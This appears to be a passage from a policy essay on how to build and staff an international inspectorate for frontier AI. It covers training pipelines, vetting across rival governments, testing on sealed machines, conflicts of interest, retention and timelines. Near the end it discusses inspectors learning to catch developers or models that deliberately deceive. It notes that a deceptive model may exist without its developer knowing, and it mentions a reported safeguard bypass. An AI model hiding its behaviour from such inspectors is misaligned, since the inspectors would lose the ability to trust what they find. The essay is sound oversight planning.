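Secondees who go home after two years don't change when the agency reaches 150. They are useful in the first year, when they can inspect and teach before anyone else is ready. They will shorten the whole build-up only if the agency persuades some of them to stay.

Classes of 80 would take the agency past 150 inspectors in two years even with heavy losses, but they would be hard to train and fill. With four trainees to a team, the agency would have to arrange 20 practice inspections every six months, or five a year at each of eight developers, and few developers would accept that many. If a third of recruits must be frontier specialists, as on the mixed teams described earlier, the agency would also have to find about 53 of them a year, which is more people than METR employs.

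Starting with classes of 40 and moving to 60 is more plausible, since the first graduates can help supervise later classes. This plan still needs about 40 frontier specialists a year once the classes grow. The pass rate also matters, because an agency that admits weak candidates to fill a class will later either fail more of them or lower its standard, and only lowering the standard makes the published numbers look good.

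### Secrets, loyalties and better offers

An international agency's inspectors must be acceptable to several governments that spy on each other, whereas a national inspectorate can rely on one government's security vetting. An American clearance won't reassure China, for example. Inspection treaties usually deal with this by letting a state refuse individual inspectors. States can abuse that right, as Iran arguably did in 2023 when it barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. An AI treaty could limit the number of refusals, but the agency would still need some spare inspectors of different nationalities for each speciality.

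In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a way around their safeguards was reported. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days. Inspectors would want far more access than ordinary users have, including to versions without safeguards. Unless the treaty and American law both exempt inspectors, a similar order could stop an inspection overnight.

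The American government's testing methods may not be available to teach either. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency had the job of designing the framework, which the White House says it will keep secret. The reviewers would be good candidates for instructors, but they couldn't explain their methods to a class that included foreign officials.

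Inspectors can test a model without taking its weights away. They can run the tests on the developer's computers, though the developer may then learn what the tests are. They could instead use a sealed machine at the developer's site that neither side can open alone, which is better for both, but engineers whom both sides trust would have to build it. The agency would also struggle to supply much computing power itself, since nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, as Hatheway points out.

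Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive information, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This would reassure a company, but in an international team the choice of who sees the information is political. If only American inspectors can examine the internals of an American model, a Chinese colleague has to take their word for what they found. The agency could require that inspectors from at least two countries see any evidence on which a finding depends, and it could agree with the host government before the inspection on which inspectors are acceptable.

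Some inspectors would acquire dangerous knowledge. Someone who can tell whether an AI model would help to make a biological weapon knows what useful help looks like, and probably also which questions produce it. Inspectors take this knowledge with them when they leave, and in the slower version of the model 131 people leave within five years. Most inspectors don't need this knowledge. Trainees can learn to test an AI model with harmless stand-ins, such as getting it to reveal a password planted in it, while a small group works with the real biological and cyber material. But other team members, including the lead, will then find it harder to question that group's conclusions.

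Governments may also expect favours from the people they lend. UN staff are forbidden to take instructions from any government, but a secondee from a ministry or institute usually has a job there to return to. This is a reason to keep secondees out of inspections in their own country and, when enough other people are available, in its main rivals. The September letter from evaluators also asks companies to let evaluators say publicly when they disagree with each other. An international agency should let its inspectors do the same. Readers could then at least see if a seconded inspector dissented from every finding against companies at home.

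Developers are a larger threat to staffing than governments are. Hatheway says that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems already work for the companies that build them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that someone hired from a developer may own shares they can't yet sell. The agency could give the recruit other work until they can sell the shares, or not assign them to that company. Either would make scarce people less useful in the first year or two.

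Developers can also hire inspectors away. If 15% of inspectors left each year, the average stay would be about six years, and at 30% it would be a little under three. Three years sounds more realistic for people with recent experience of frontier AI and several companies bidding for them. The agency could therefore offer frontier specialists well-paid three-year contracts that bar them from joining any developer they had inspected for a year after they leave. It could offer longer careers to governance and security inspectors, whom fewer companies try to hire. Specialists who returned to national institutes would still be useful to the wider field, and some might come back as instructors.

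### From a first team to one that can catch cheats

These estimates start on the day the agency has money and can hire. They leave out the time governments need to negotiate and ratify a treaty, which could easily be longer.

A first team able to inspect a few sites would take about nine to 18 months to prepare. An existing team can start quickly when the company wants it there, as METR did when it entered Anthropic about a month after Dario Amodei proposed the arrangement. An international agency would need six to 12 months to borrow and vet 30 secondees, who would then need three to six months to train together and carry out a trial inspection. The team could then check shutdown procedures and incident reports and repeat a few capability tests. Since it would also be teaching the first class of inspectors, it could probably manage only two or three inspections at a time.

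An inspectorate would still need continued permission to enter the facilities it inspects, which more training can't secure. IAEA inspectors, for example, have been unable to visit Iran's key nuclear facilities since June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

A full inspectorate would take roughly three and a half to five and a half years. The basic model gives 42 months. With 30% annual losses and six extra months to hire or train each class, the total rises to 66 months. Larger classes could shorten this if developers provided enough practice inspections. Judging by the chemical weapons inspectorate, 150 inspectors would also need at least as many support staff.

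An inspectorate able to detect deliberate deception is much further away, perhaps five to ten years. Inspectors can't learn to use methods that don't work yet, and Brundage and colleagues didn't consider their two highest assurance levels feasible in January 2026. The estimate could break down as two to four years to make tamper-evident training records and computer monitoring reliable, one or two for developers to install them, and two to four for inspectors to practise against people trying to fool them, though each figure is a guess. Some of the work could overlap, but a government that refused unannounced visits could also delay it indefinitely.

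Most inspectors would still have little experience even after the agency reached its target size. At month 42 in the basic model, only about 44 of the 158 inspectors have been qualified for at least two years. Even an established inspectorate can miss a great deal. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites during the 1980s while a secret weapons programme was under way, and the agency didn't adopt its model agreement for broader inspection powers until 1997. AI inspectors would also face the problem that an honest company might have a deceptive model without knowing it.

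Governments could shorten this last stage without waiting for a treaty. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research on the missing methods, and they want leading developers to try those methods in early pilots. The companies that signed in Paris could offer one data centre and one training run for a pilot in which a team from several countries tries to find what another team has hidden in them.
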